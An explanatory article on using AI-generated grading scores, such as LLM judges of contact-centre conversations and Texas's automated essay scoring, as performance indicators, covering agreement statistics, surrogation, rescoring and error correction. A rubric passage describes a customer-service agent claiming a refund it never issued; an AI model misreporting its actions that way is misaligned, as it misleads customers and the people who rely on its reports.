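# AI-generated assessment scores as key performance indicators: when to trust them and how they are gamed

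## What is an AI-generated score, and why does it become a key performance indicator?

An AI-generated assessment score is a number or verdict that an AI system gives to a piece of work, such as a customer conversation, a school essay, a block of code or another AI system's answer. Today the grader is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, known in research papers as an "LLM judge". The broader term "AI scorer" also covers older grading programs that don't use language models.

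A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number that an organisation uses to judge its success and on which decisions, pay or releases depend. Whether a score is a KPI therefore depends on how people use it. A pass rate that a supervisor only glances at becomes a KPI once a bonus or the release of a new chatbot depends on it.

In a hypothetical contact centre, 50 advisers each handle 200 conversations a month, 10,000 in total. The manager wants to know how often they solve the customer's problem, which is the target quality, the thing the score should capture. She cannot observe it directly, because a customer whose broadband is still down may ring again, leave for a competitor or give up. So she writes a rubric, the criteria the AI scorer must apply: the adviser found out what was wrong, gave correct information, kept to the refund policy, and ended with a fix or a transfer to the right team.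 The AI scorer reads every transcript and passes or fails it against the rubric. In the first month it passes 7,600 conversations, so the dashboard shows 76%.

To check those verdicts, the manager needs something to compare them with. A senior supervisor could read some of the same transcripts and judge them herself. Her verdict is a reference label, which is a human expert's judgement, or another accepted standard, used to check a score. Even a reference label can fail to capture the target quality, because a transcript may satisfy both the rubric and an experienced reader when the customer's broadband still doesn't work.

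### How the number is made

Someone first has to assemble what the model will read. In the contact-centre tests of *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), the AI scorer receives the company's instructions and policies, the turns of the conversation, and a log of "tool calls", the commands by which a customer-service agent looks up an order or issues a refund. (The agent in those tests is itself a language model, so one model grades another.)

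The model that does the scoring receives the rubric as ordinary text. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) prints an example. Under its rubric, an agent that claims a refund it never issued has committed a "hallucinated action", whereas a refund command that visibly fails counts only as an error in tool use. The instruction also tells the model to judge the agent "only on information it could actually see". This is fair to the agent, but it means that an agent that repeats an out-of-date price from the company's own files can earn full marks while misleading the customer.

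The model then writes its verdict. Because a language model produces text, the score is first written as text, perhaps some reasoning followed by the character "4". *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), a paper on sales conversations, required the model to reason in writing before it scored each part of the rubric. The written reason that comes with a score is called its rationale.

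Next, software extracts the number. In *PublicAgent* (2025), a paper about a system that writes data-analysis reports, the AI scorer answers in JSON, a format of labelled fields. A program can read the verdict without processing the explanation beside it, and the explanation is not used in later calculations.

If the rubric has several parts, the software also has to combine them, and the choice of formula matters more than one might expect. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs* uses a fixed rule. A conversation passes if three things hold:

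1. The AI scorer judged the task a success, or judged that the agent rightly transferred the customer or rightly recognised the request as out of scope.
2. It rated adherence to the prescribed workflow at 4 or more out of 5.
3. It found no hallucinated action.

The AI scorer also rates tool use, communication, efficiency and compliance with guardrails (refusing forbidden requests, protecting private data). The rule for passing uses none of these ratings, so a conversation could pass even with the lowest mark for guardrails.

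The sales rubric instead uses a weighted average: 20% each for finding out what the customer needs, empathy and pacing, 15% for handling objections, 10% each for memory of the conversation and accuracy about products and prices, and 5% for consistency with the brand. A salesbot that gets everything about the product wrong, scoring 1 for accuracy and 5 for all the rest, would still get 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 out of 5. Under the contact-centre rule, a single hallucinated action fails the whole conversation. Managers, not the AI scorer, decide what matters in each formula. Lowering the workflow threshold from 4 to 3 could raise the pass rate with no change in any conversation.

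The last step is averaging. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), three trained annotators and a set of AI scorers applied the same rubric to 242 retail and telecom conversations, and the researchers took the mean of each set of scores. In the invented contact centre, the average is 7,600 divided by 10,000, or 76%. This average doesn't show how the failures are spread across advisers. It could come from 50 advisers who each fail about a quarter of their conversations, or from a dozen who fail nearly all of theirs.

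### One item alone, or two side by side

The contact-centre example uses pointwise grading, in which the AI scorer rates one item at a time. In pairwise grading, it compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs* applies both methods to summaries written by two language models. For the pairwise comparisons, the researchers show each pair in both orders to measure position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position.

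*PublicAgent* turns pairwise verdicts into a percentage by counting a win as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0, then averaging over all the queries. The result is a win rate against a particular opponent. A chatbot that beats its predecessor 70% of the time may be good, or it may only be better than a very bad predecessor. Pairwise grading suits a choice between two models that have answered the same requests. It fits a monthly KPI badly because no two advisers have the same conversation with the same customer, and because the manager wants to know how good the service is, not just how one part of it compares with another. Most scores on dashboards are therefore likely to be pointwise.

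Language-model scorers also differ from older trained scoring engines, some of which have marked school tests for decades. The builders of such an engine pick measurable features of a text, such as length, vocabulary and grammatical errors, and then fit a statistical formula that uses them to predict the marks human graders gave to a large set of examples. The engine works for the kind of task it was trained on, and a new exam question may require another round of human marking. A language model needs only a rubric, so a manager can write one and have 10,000 scores by the next day.

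This convenience means an organisation can run a language-model score for years without collecting any reference labels, a drawback that is easy to overlook. Developers of the older kind of engine had to collect human marks before they could build it, so some reference labels existed from the start.

### Why the score pushes other indicators aside

Suppose that before the invented contact centre introduced the AI scorer, its supervisors graded four conversations per adviser each month. That came to 200 conversations, or 2% of the total, and took 50 hours at 15 minutes each. Grading all 10,000 by hand would take 2,500 hours, the full-time work of about 16 people.

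Four conversations are also a very small sample for judging anyone. If 76% of an adviser's conversations would pass, a random sample of four will all pass in about one month out of three (0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33), and no more than two will pass in about one month out of four. The adviser can look excellent in March and alarming in April without having changed. Grading 200 conversations removes most of this random variation, which is a real gain, but it doesn't correct the AI scorer's own mistakes, which full coverage repeats on a larger scale.

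Speed helps too, because a manager can see yesterday's pass rate this morning. But the score's main attraction may be its single scale. The usual contact-centre indicators each describe one part of the service: average call length, repeat calls, the survey that a minority of customers fill in. An AI scorer can rate a billing query, a furious complaint and a chatbot exchange on the same pass-or-fail scale, so the results can go into one chart. *PublicAgent* also argues that human review of long texts is costly and inconsistent, whereas language models apply criteria uniformly. The arithmetic above supports the point about cost, but each organisation would have to test whether its own scorer is uniform.

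The best cross-country evidence on how widely employers manage by such numbers comes from a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) and summarised in the policy brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* The survey asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. One is monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls and emails. Others are setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard.

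| Country or group | Firms with at least one tool | Firms with tools to evaluate workers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 11% |

These figures set only a loose upper limit on the use of AI scoring. The OECD points out that the tools need not involve AI and attributes the high totals to its broad definition, which counts a firm as an adopter even if its software only allocates shifts. Some 60% of managers reported that their own decisions had improved, and they attributed this to more information, speed and autonomy. AI scores appeal for much the same reasons. Nearly two-thirds of managers also had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong (28%), and almost as many (27%) said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions. So a fair number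 of managers already act on outputs they cannot explain. The survey did not check the reported improvement in decisions against results.

### When the number stands in for the goal

Managers who track a convenient number can lose sight of the goal it represents and act as though the number were the goal. Accounting researchers call this surrogation. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term in *Lost in Translation* and tested the effect in two experiments on pay. They started from attribute substitution, a theory in psychology which holds that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager trying to judge whether the company is serving customers well may instead answer the easier question of whether the pass rate is up.

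Both experiments supported the researchers' prediction that managers would surrogate more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several measures of the same goal. Seeing several imperfect measures presumably reminds people that none of them is the goal itself. A second paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), found that managers who had helped choose the strategy surrogated less.

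Later work, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause the effect, even without pay tied to it. It also supported the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal separate. A manager who puts the pass rate on a wall screen "for information only" may therefore already have started the process.

None of this research concerned AI scores, so applying it to them is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. An AI scorer that reduces a seven-part rubric to one figure recreates the single-measure condition in which Choi and colleagues found surrogation strongest. If the pass rate on the dashboard rises from 76% to 84%, a manager who treats the score as service quality itself will report that service has improved, rather than reporting the higher pass rate and asking whether repeat calls have fallen.

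Something similar can happen to readers outside the organisation. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show the public how much of the work of building AI is now done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

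This is the same process as in the contact centre, on a larger scale. The work being scored is a set of research tasks, which Anthropic traced through Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. The rubric is the automation scale, and Anthropic says it used its own models to rate how far Claude leads the work. The company's caveats include the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

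The caveat matters more for the index's level than for its rise. Leniency alone can't easily explain the rise, since a scorer that assigned "leads" at random would have done so in February too. The level is less certain because nearly two-thirds of the work is rated AL3, one level below AL4, and the distinction between "close direction" and "supervision" is a matter of judgement. If the models wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%.

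METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR concluded that the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. That makes a large role for Claude more believable, but the finding is about how fast the models improve and doesn't check the grading of the tasks behind the 26%. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index itself. Headlines reported the 26% but mostly left out the human supervisor in the definition of AL4.

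### Finding faults, comparing, rewarding

How accurate a score has to be depends on its use. Finding faults requires the least accuracy, because a supervisor reads the conversations the AI scorer flags and loses 15 minutes to a wrong flag. The scorer misses some bad conversations, but the earlier practice of checking 2% of conversations by hand missed nearly all of them.

When a manager uses AI-generated scores to rank advisers, compare one month with another or choose between two chatbots, an error that affects every score equally largely cancels out, but an uneven error can distort the comparison. For example, if the AI scorer is harsher on conversations about refunds, the refunds team can end up at the bottom of the leaderboard even if its advisers do good work.

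When scores are used for rewards, each verdict can cost somebody money. Firms seem to be more cautious about this use. Across the six countries in the OECD survey, 23% of firms had software that rewards good performance and 14% had software that sanctions poor performance. Unlike the other uses, rewards also give people a reason to care about the score itself, however accurate it becomes.

An organisation can move from one use of the score to the next without deciding to. In its first month, the invented contact centre uses the AI scorer to pick out conversations for coaching. In the second, the manager has a pass rate for every adviser, so she puts up a leaderboard. In the third, she offers a bonus to anyone who reaches 80%, which is 160 passes out of 200. If the scorer wrongly fails two conversations, an adviser who should have 160 passes gets 158 and misses the bonus. The bonus also exposes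 the pass rate to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target.

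## How well does the score agree with expert judgement?

The manager of the invented contact centre can begin by asking her senior supervisor to grade 200 conversations without seeing the grades the AI scorer has already given them. These conversations form a calibration sample, a set of items that have both a score and a reference label, which here is the supervisor's grade. Some of the usual ways of comparing the two sets of grades can make a useless scorer look excellent.

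### Measuring agreement

Exact agreement is the share of items on which the AI score and the reference label are identical. It is easy to explain, but on a scale with many points it counts a small difference the same as a large one. Mean absolute error reflects the size of the differences by averaging the distance between score and label, regardless of which is higher. If a supervisor's reference labels for three conversations are 5, 4 and 2, and the AI scorer gives all three a 4, the distances are 1, 0 and 2, so the mean absolute error is one point.

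Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means they don't rise or fall together at all. An AI scorer that marks every conversation one point below the supervisor has a correlation of 1 with her marks but an exact agreement of zero. That scorer could be used to find the best conversation, but not to decide which ones deserve a 4, because it would give those a 3.

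None of these measures accounts for agreement by chance. Suppose the advisers are so good that the supervisor passes 190 of the 200 conversations, and the manager tries two scorers.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Good conversations passed (of 190) | 190 | 178 |
| Bad conversations failed (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Exact agreement | 95% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.50 |

Scorer A passes everything unread. It still wins on exact agreement, although Scorer B catches eight of the ten bad conversations. (Statisticians call the shares behind the first two rows sensitivity and specificity.)

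Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if they kept their overall pass rates but handed out the passes at random. The supervisor passes 95% of conversations and Scorer B passes 90%, so by chance they would both pass 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% and both fail 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%, for a total of 86%. Kappa is then (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.50. For Scorer A, chance agreement is 95%, the same as its actual agreement, so kappa is zero.

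Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of good and bad work in the sample. With the same error rates, Scorer B would reach a kappa of about 0.74 if half the conversations in the sample were bad. Kappas from teams with very different failure rates are therefore not comparable.

For marks on a scale, weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily. In the common quadratic version, a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The Texas Education Agency uses this version to check the scoring engine that marks most of the written answers in the state's school tests. Its *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports a weighted kappa of 0.90 for the ideas in eighth-grade essays, marked from 0 to 6. The engine and the human graders gave the same mark only 53.7% of the time, so the 0.90 does not mean that nine marks in ten matched. Most of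 the remaining marks were one point apart.

### Experts disagree too

If a second senior supervisor grades the same 200 conversations, and each supervisor is wrong about one in ten, independently of the other, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. A flawless scorer would agree with either supervisor only 90% of the time. Because of this limit, known as the human ceiling, a scorer's agreement figure is meaningful only when compared with the figure for two humans.

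Texas's figures look good by that standard. On short answers from a random sample, two human graders gave the same mark 84.8% of the time, and the engine agreed with the human mark 87.1% of the time. Part of the engine's lead probably comes from how the Texas Education Agency made the comparison. It compared two single human readings with each other, but compared the engine's marks with the final marks, after an expert had settled any disagreement between readers. A scorer that imitates human marks may also copy the mistakes that human graders share, and each copied mistake counts as agreement. On essays, trained graders with a rubric gave the same mark 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the school grade and the criterion.

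Ratings of staff are even less reliable. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two data sets with about 4,500 managers in all. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates had rated each manager, and the managers had also rated themselves. The raters' personal tendencies, such as general leniency, accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one data set and 53% in the other, more than twice as much as the performance of the person being rated (21% and 25%).

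Later researchers have questioned how much of this is error. Hoffman, Lance and colleagues (2010), in *Rater source effects are alive and well after all*, argued that earlier models had hidden real differences between the viewpoints of bosses, peers and subordinates. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, again found that raters accounted for about half or more of the variation in supervisors' ratings. But if one supervisor sees an employee with clients and another sees the same person organising deliveries, their ratings may differ and both can be right. Jackson and colleagues suggested that about a third of the systematic rater variation could be real information, based on an estimate from research on assessment centres.

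Estimates of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee have risen. A 1996 review, *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, put it at 0.52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found 0.65, with 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others.

Graders of transcripts should agree more closely than that, because they all read the same conversation. Jackson and colleagues cite a provisional figure of about 0.80 for pairs of raters who watch the same person at the same time. If the two supervisors at the contact centre fall far short of that figure, the rubric is probably too vague, and the manager should rewrite it before she blames the AI scorer.

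These findings partly favour the AI scorer. If it grades everybody, no adviser loses a bonus for having the strictest supervisor. But a single AI scorer's quirks don't cancel out across the centre, as those of five supervisors partly do.

### Telling similar work apart

Scores with a good overall correlation can still fail to show which of several similar pieces of work is best. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts (requests to a chatbot) from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt came with four serious answers from versions of Meta's Llama models. GPT-5 marked each answer separately from 0 to 100. The data set also included a reference label for each answer, which Landesberg describes as a proxy for true quality.

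Across all the answers, scores and labels correlated at 0.47, a level many teams would accept. Landesberg then used the scores to pick the best of the four answers to each prompt and measured recovery, which is the gain over a random pick as a share of the gain from a perfect pick. For example, if four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random pick is worth 0.74 on average, so a scorer whose picks averaged 0.82 would recover half of the possible gain. GPT-5 recovered 21.0% and found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

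All four answers to a prompt tend to be good if the prompt is easy and mediocre if it is hard. Such differences between prompts made up 81% of the variation in the labels and 74% of the variation in the scores. Scores and labels can therefore correlate across the whole data set simply because both are higher on easy prompts. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, leaving only the differences between answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27.

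Those differences contribute only about 0.06 of the overall 0.47, calculated from the paper's numbers as 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19). A scorer whose preferences among rival answers were random would still have reached about 0.41.

Coarse marking added to the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available marks and gave both answers the same mark in 67% of pairs, so the choice between those answers was random. Doubtful labels can't be the whole explanation either, because recovery was still only 30% on 512 mathematics problems, where an answer is simply right or wrong.

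The choice of scorer mattered a great deal, as a smaller test on 500 of the prompts showed.

| AI scorer | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Language models can evidently do much better than the main result suggests, and newer ones may do better still. But the overall correlation made all five look better than the other figure did.

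The choice of test items can inflate a scorer's results even more. Landesberg's dataset also contained a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including those answers in the analysis raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling decent answers apart. An AI scorer's results get the same boost when a supplier demonstrates it on a mixture of excellent and terrible calls.

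Landesberg compared GPT-5's pairwise verdicts on 7,000 pairs of answers with the marks it gave each answer separately. Pairwise grading reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 could apparently distinguish many answers to which it had given the same mark.

That gain was measured on a choice between two answers rather than four, and 500 of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately bad one. When Landesberg ran all six comparisons among four answers, pairwise grading did worse than separate marks, even though it required processing at least twice as much text. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. These samples are small, and the 40 prompts are very unlikely to be typical, because 79.8% is far above GPT-5's result in the main test. Still, a manager who plans to use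 pairwise grading should test it on the decision she will actually make.

### What this means for a leaderboard

In a contact centre, the type of conversation corresponds to the prompt. Password resets usually go well, while disputed bills often go badly. The supervisor and the AI scorer will both tend to score the resets higher, which can produce a fairly high correlation even if the scorer can't distinguish a well-handled dispute from a badly handled one.

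Differences in the mix of work advisers handle distort their ranking even when the scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose two equally skilled advisers would each pass on 90% of resets and 60% of disputes. One handles 150 resets and 50 disputes, gets 135 + 30 = 165 passes, or 82.5%, and earns the bonus for reaching 80%. The other handles 50 resets and 150 disputes, gets 45 + 90 = 135 passes, or 67.5%, and misses the bonus.

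So the manager should compare advisers within one kind of conversation, and check the scorer on that kind too. She could take pairs of disputed-bill conversations in which the supervisor thinks one adviser did better, and count how often the AI scorer gives that adviser the higher mark. Random scoring would agree with the supervisor half the time.

Landesberg didn't study staff. Unlike the experiment, staff rankings average many verdicts, 200 for each adviser's pass rate, so even a weak signal in each conversation can add up to a useful one. But averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference, such as one for long answers, so two teams doing the same work equally well could get very different pass rates because one writes more.

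### What human re-marking found in Texas

In Texas, machine scores from the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) feed an indicator with serious consequences. The test uses an AI scoring engine of the older, trained kind. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), the state education agency built the engine from 3,000 answers that humans had scored in two rounds. In spring 2024 the engine alone scored about 72% of 9.7 million reading and writing answers. Human graders scored the rest, which included a random tenth and answers the engine had scored with low confidence.

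The results go into A–F ratings for about 9,100 campuses. Repeated failing grades can close a school or put its whole district under state control (KERA News, *Texas schools see modest improvement in 2026 A-F ratings*, 2026).

Districts can ask for a human re-mark. They made 64,489 requests for reading tests in spring 2026, up from 2,758 two years earlier, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). About one in five of those requests, more than 13,300, led to a higher score.

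The re-marked papers were not a random sample, so this doesn't mean that the engine gets one paper in five wrong. A district pays $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes, which gives it a reason to send the papers most likely to gain. The state already re-marks students who fall one point short of the next performance level. In *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026), a Texas Tribune article republished by KSAT, one district said that it therefore sent in students who were two points short. The article also reports that Northside, near San Antonio, used internal modelling to choose 60 tests from one campus, and that three of them reached a higher level.

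Scores also can't go down on review, as The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported. That rule alone would produce many increases. In the 2024 random sample, engine and human differed on roughly 40% to 50% of essay marks, but their averages were nearly equal, so the human mark must have been higher in something like half of those cases. Re-marking random essays and keeping only the increases could plausibly raise the marks of one in five. This comparison is rough, since the review procedure may differ from ordinary marking, but it shows that an unbiased engine could have produced the statewide figure.

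Human graders had originally given 42% of the scores that were later corrected, although they mark only about a quarter of the papers. This doesn't prove that humans are worse, because they get the answers that are difficult for the engine to score.

Dallas's 2025 rescoring results are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted received higher scores.

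Automatic zeros may partly explain what happened in Dallas, though this is a guess. In spring 2024, about 15% of third-grade essays received a zero without a human grader because they had fewer than nine words or were mostly copied text. The Texas Education Agency leaves such answers out of its agreement statistics, so good agreement figures are not evidence that these answers were scored correctly.

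In its defence, the state said that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests, but that isn't an error rate either, since nobody re-marked most of the others. The random sample is much better evidence, and in that sample the engine met the agency's standards. A Texas court that ruled for the state in July 2025 noted that a re-mark can show that the engine and a human disagree without showing which of them is right.

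Small corrections can still change the ratings. Dallas estimated that re-marks in 2026 lifted five campuses by a letter grade. In Arlington, 38 campuses scored higher after re-marking in December 2025, and at least one rose from an F to a D, according to The Austin Chronicle. Errors also occur in answers the engine didn't score. When the state re-marked short typed answers in September 2026, none of which the engine had scored, a Galveston middle school gained six points, Texas Public Radio (2026) reported. Since re-marking only raises scores, a district that requests more of it can improve its ratings even if its students' writing hasn't improved.

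### When errors fall on one group

An AI scorer can match human graders on average and still be too harsh on one group. In Texas, that group may be younger children. Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, another district near San Antonio, told KSAT that scores changed on 133 of the 452 tests from grades 3 to 8 that it submitted for rescoring in 2026 (29%), compared with 11 of 145 high-school tests (8%). Because the district chose which tests to submit, these figures don't prove that the scorer is harsher on younger children, but they do justify a closer look at those children's essays.

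The agency's 2024 evaluation compares engine and human marks separately for "emergent bilingual" students, who are still learning English, and by sex, ethnicity and poverty. One measure is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the engine's average mark and the human average, divided by the spread of the marks. For the whole sample, the agency accepts a value of up to 0.15, or about 0.3 points out of 6 on the eighth-grade marks for ideas. If the engine marked bilingual students that much lower than humans did, the effect would be serious for a school with many of them, because its rating depends on how many students reach each level.

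The engine also gives an automatic zero to any answer of more than 30 characters written mainly in Spanish. Answers with many words that weren't in the engine's training essays go to a human grader, which partly protects students with unusual spelling or vocabulary. The stakes are higher in TELPAS, the state's test for students learning English, because the engine marks parts of that too, as The Texas Tribune reported.

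A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025 would let a machine mark written answers only if its training sample included disadvantaged, emergent bilingual and special-education students. This condition is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If the people who graded the training essays marked bilingual students too low, the machine would learn to do the same, and comparing its marks with the human marks would show no gap.

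Small samples can also hide a gap. If a tenth of the contact centre's customers write in a second language, a random calibration sample of 200 conversations contains only about 20 of theirs. If the AI scorer matches the supervisor on 18 of those, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The manager has to deliberately sample more of these conversations to find out whether the scorer treats them differently.

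## What do the scorer's errors do to the reported average?

An AI scorer's mistakes cancel out at only one pass rate, where the number of good conversations it wrongly fails equals the number of bad ones it wrongly passes. At any other pass rate, the reported average is too high or too low, and scoring more conversations, even 10,000, doesn't correct it.

Suppose the scorer in the invented contact centre passes 90% of good conversations (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of bad ones (its specificity). A conversation is good if the senior supervisor would pass it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two values for its main illustration.

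### From the true pass rate to the reported one

Suppose the advisers handle 6,000 of the month's 10,000 conversations well. The scorer passes 5,400 of those, and it also passes 1,200 of the 4,000 bad ones. The dashboard shows 66%, although the true rate is 60%. In general:

reported = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

For this scorer, that simplifies to 0.3 + 0.6 × true.

| True pass rate | Reported pass rate |
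|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

The centre's reported average is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above that. The 76% on the first month's dashboard is close to 75%, so it would be nearly right (the true rate would be 76.7%). But an adviser who handled every conversation well would average only 90%, and an adviser would have to handle 83.3% well to average the 80% that earns a bonus.

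The scorer's errors also shrink changes in the reported rate. If training raises the true rate from 60% to 70%, the dashboard goes from 66% to 72%, so a manager who takes it at face value will think the training added six points instead of ten. The reported change is the true change multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. A perfect scorer has a J of 1. A scorer that passes everything unread has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0 and its reported rate is 100% whatever the advisers do.

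The reported rate can also change when the quality of service hasn't. If specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the scorer passes 1,600 of the 4,000 bad conversations instead of 1,200. The reported rate rises from 66% to 70%, and nothing on the dashboard distinguishes this from better service. A supplier's update to the model could cause the fall in specificity, and so could advisers learning what the scorer lets through.

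### Working backwards

The formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

true = (reported + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where a test's errors can make a disease look more or less common than it is. For the contact centre, the correction gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 60%.

The manager doesn't know the two error rates, so she has to estimate them from a calibration sample. Suppose the supervisor grades 200 randomly drawn conversations and passes 120 of them. The scorer passes 108 of those 120 and fails 56 of the other 80, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7. A different sample might have given slightly different estimates. If the scorer had failed only 52 of the 80, the estimated specificity would have been 0.65. That change of four verdicts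 out of 200 would have lowered the corrected pass rate by nearly four points, to about 56%.

That is why the corrected rate needs a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. Lee and colleagues' interval allows for chance in the scored conversations and in the good and bad conversations the supervisor graded. It also divides the combined uncertainty by J, so it is very wide when the scorer is weak. For the contact centre, it runs from about 51% to 69%.

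An interval that ignored the scorer's errors would run from 65% to 67%, which looks far more precise than the corrected interval but misses the true rate. In simulations with 1,000 scored items and 200 labelled ones, such intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values near the crossover. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### How many conversations does the supervisor have to grade?

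Lee and colleagues give one case in which about 200 labelled items bring the interval under 10 points. The scorer in that case has the same error rates as the contact centre's, but the reported rate is 30%, which is what such a scorer reports when every item is bad. The corrected rate is therefore close to zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. For a true rate of 60%, the same formula requires about 650 labels. At 15 minutes each, these would take the supervisor more than 160 hours.

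The manager could instead ignore the AI scorer and estimate the pass rate from her own random sample of 200 grades. That gives 60% plus or minus 6.8 points, which is narrower than the corrected interval. So in this example, combining the 10,000 AI verdicts with her grades would make the estimate less precise.

This holds beyond the invented numbers. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats hand grading with the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction is never better unless both exceed about 0.85. At 0.9, it is better when the true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven language models they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons. An organisation therefore has to measure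 its scorer's accuracy on its own work, because knowing which model it uses is little guide to whether the correction will help.

### Correcting by the average gap

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same labels. It measures how far the scorer's average is from the supervisor's on the conversations they both graded, without using sensitivity or specificity. In the calibration sample, the scorer passed 132 conversations (108 good and 24 bad) and the supervisor passed 120, so the scorer's pass rate was six points too high. Subtracting six points from the 66% on the dashboard gives 60%.

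The usual refinement also adjusts how much weight the AI scores get. If the scorer is weak, its scores get little weight and the estimate relies mostly on the supervisor's grades. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed weight, the estimate is right on average even if the scorer is biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

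The methods compare as follows for the contact centre, using the published variance formulas and a true pass rate of 60%.

| Method | 95% interval from 200 labels | Labels needed for an interval 10 points wide |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's grades alone | 60% ± 6.8 | about 370 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 60% ± 8.7 | about 650 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% ± 5.9 | about 280 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 60% ± 5.4 | about 230 |

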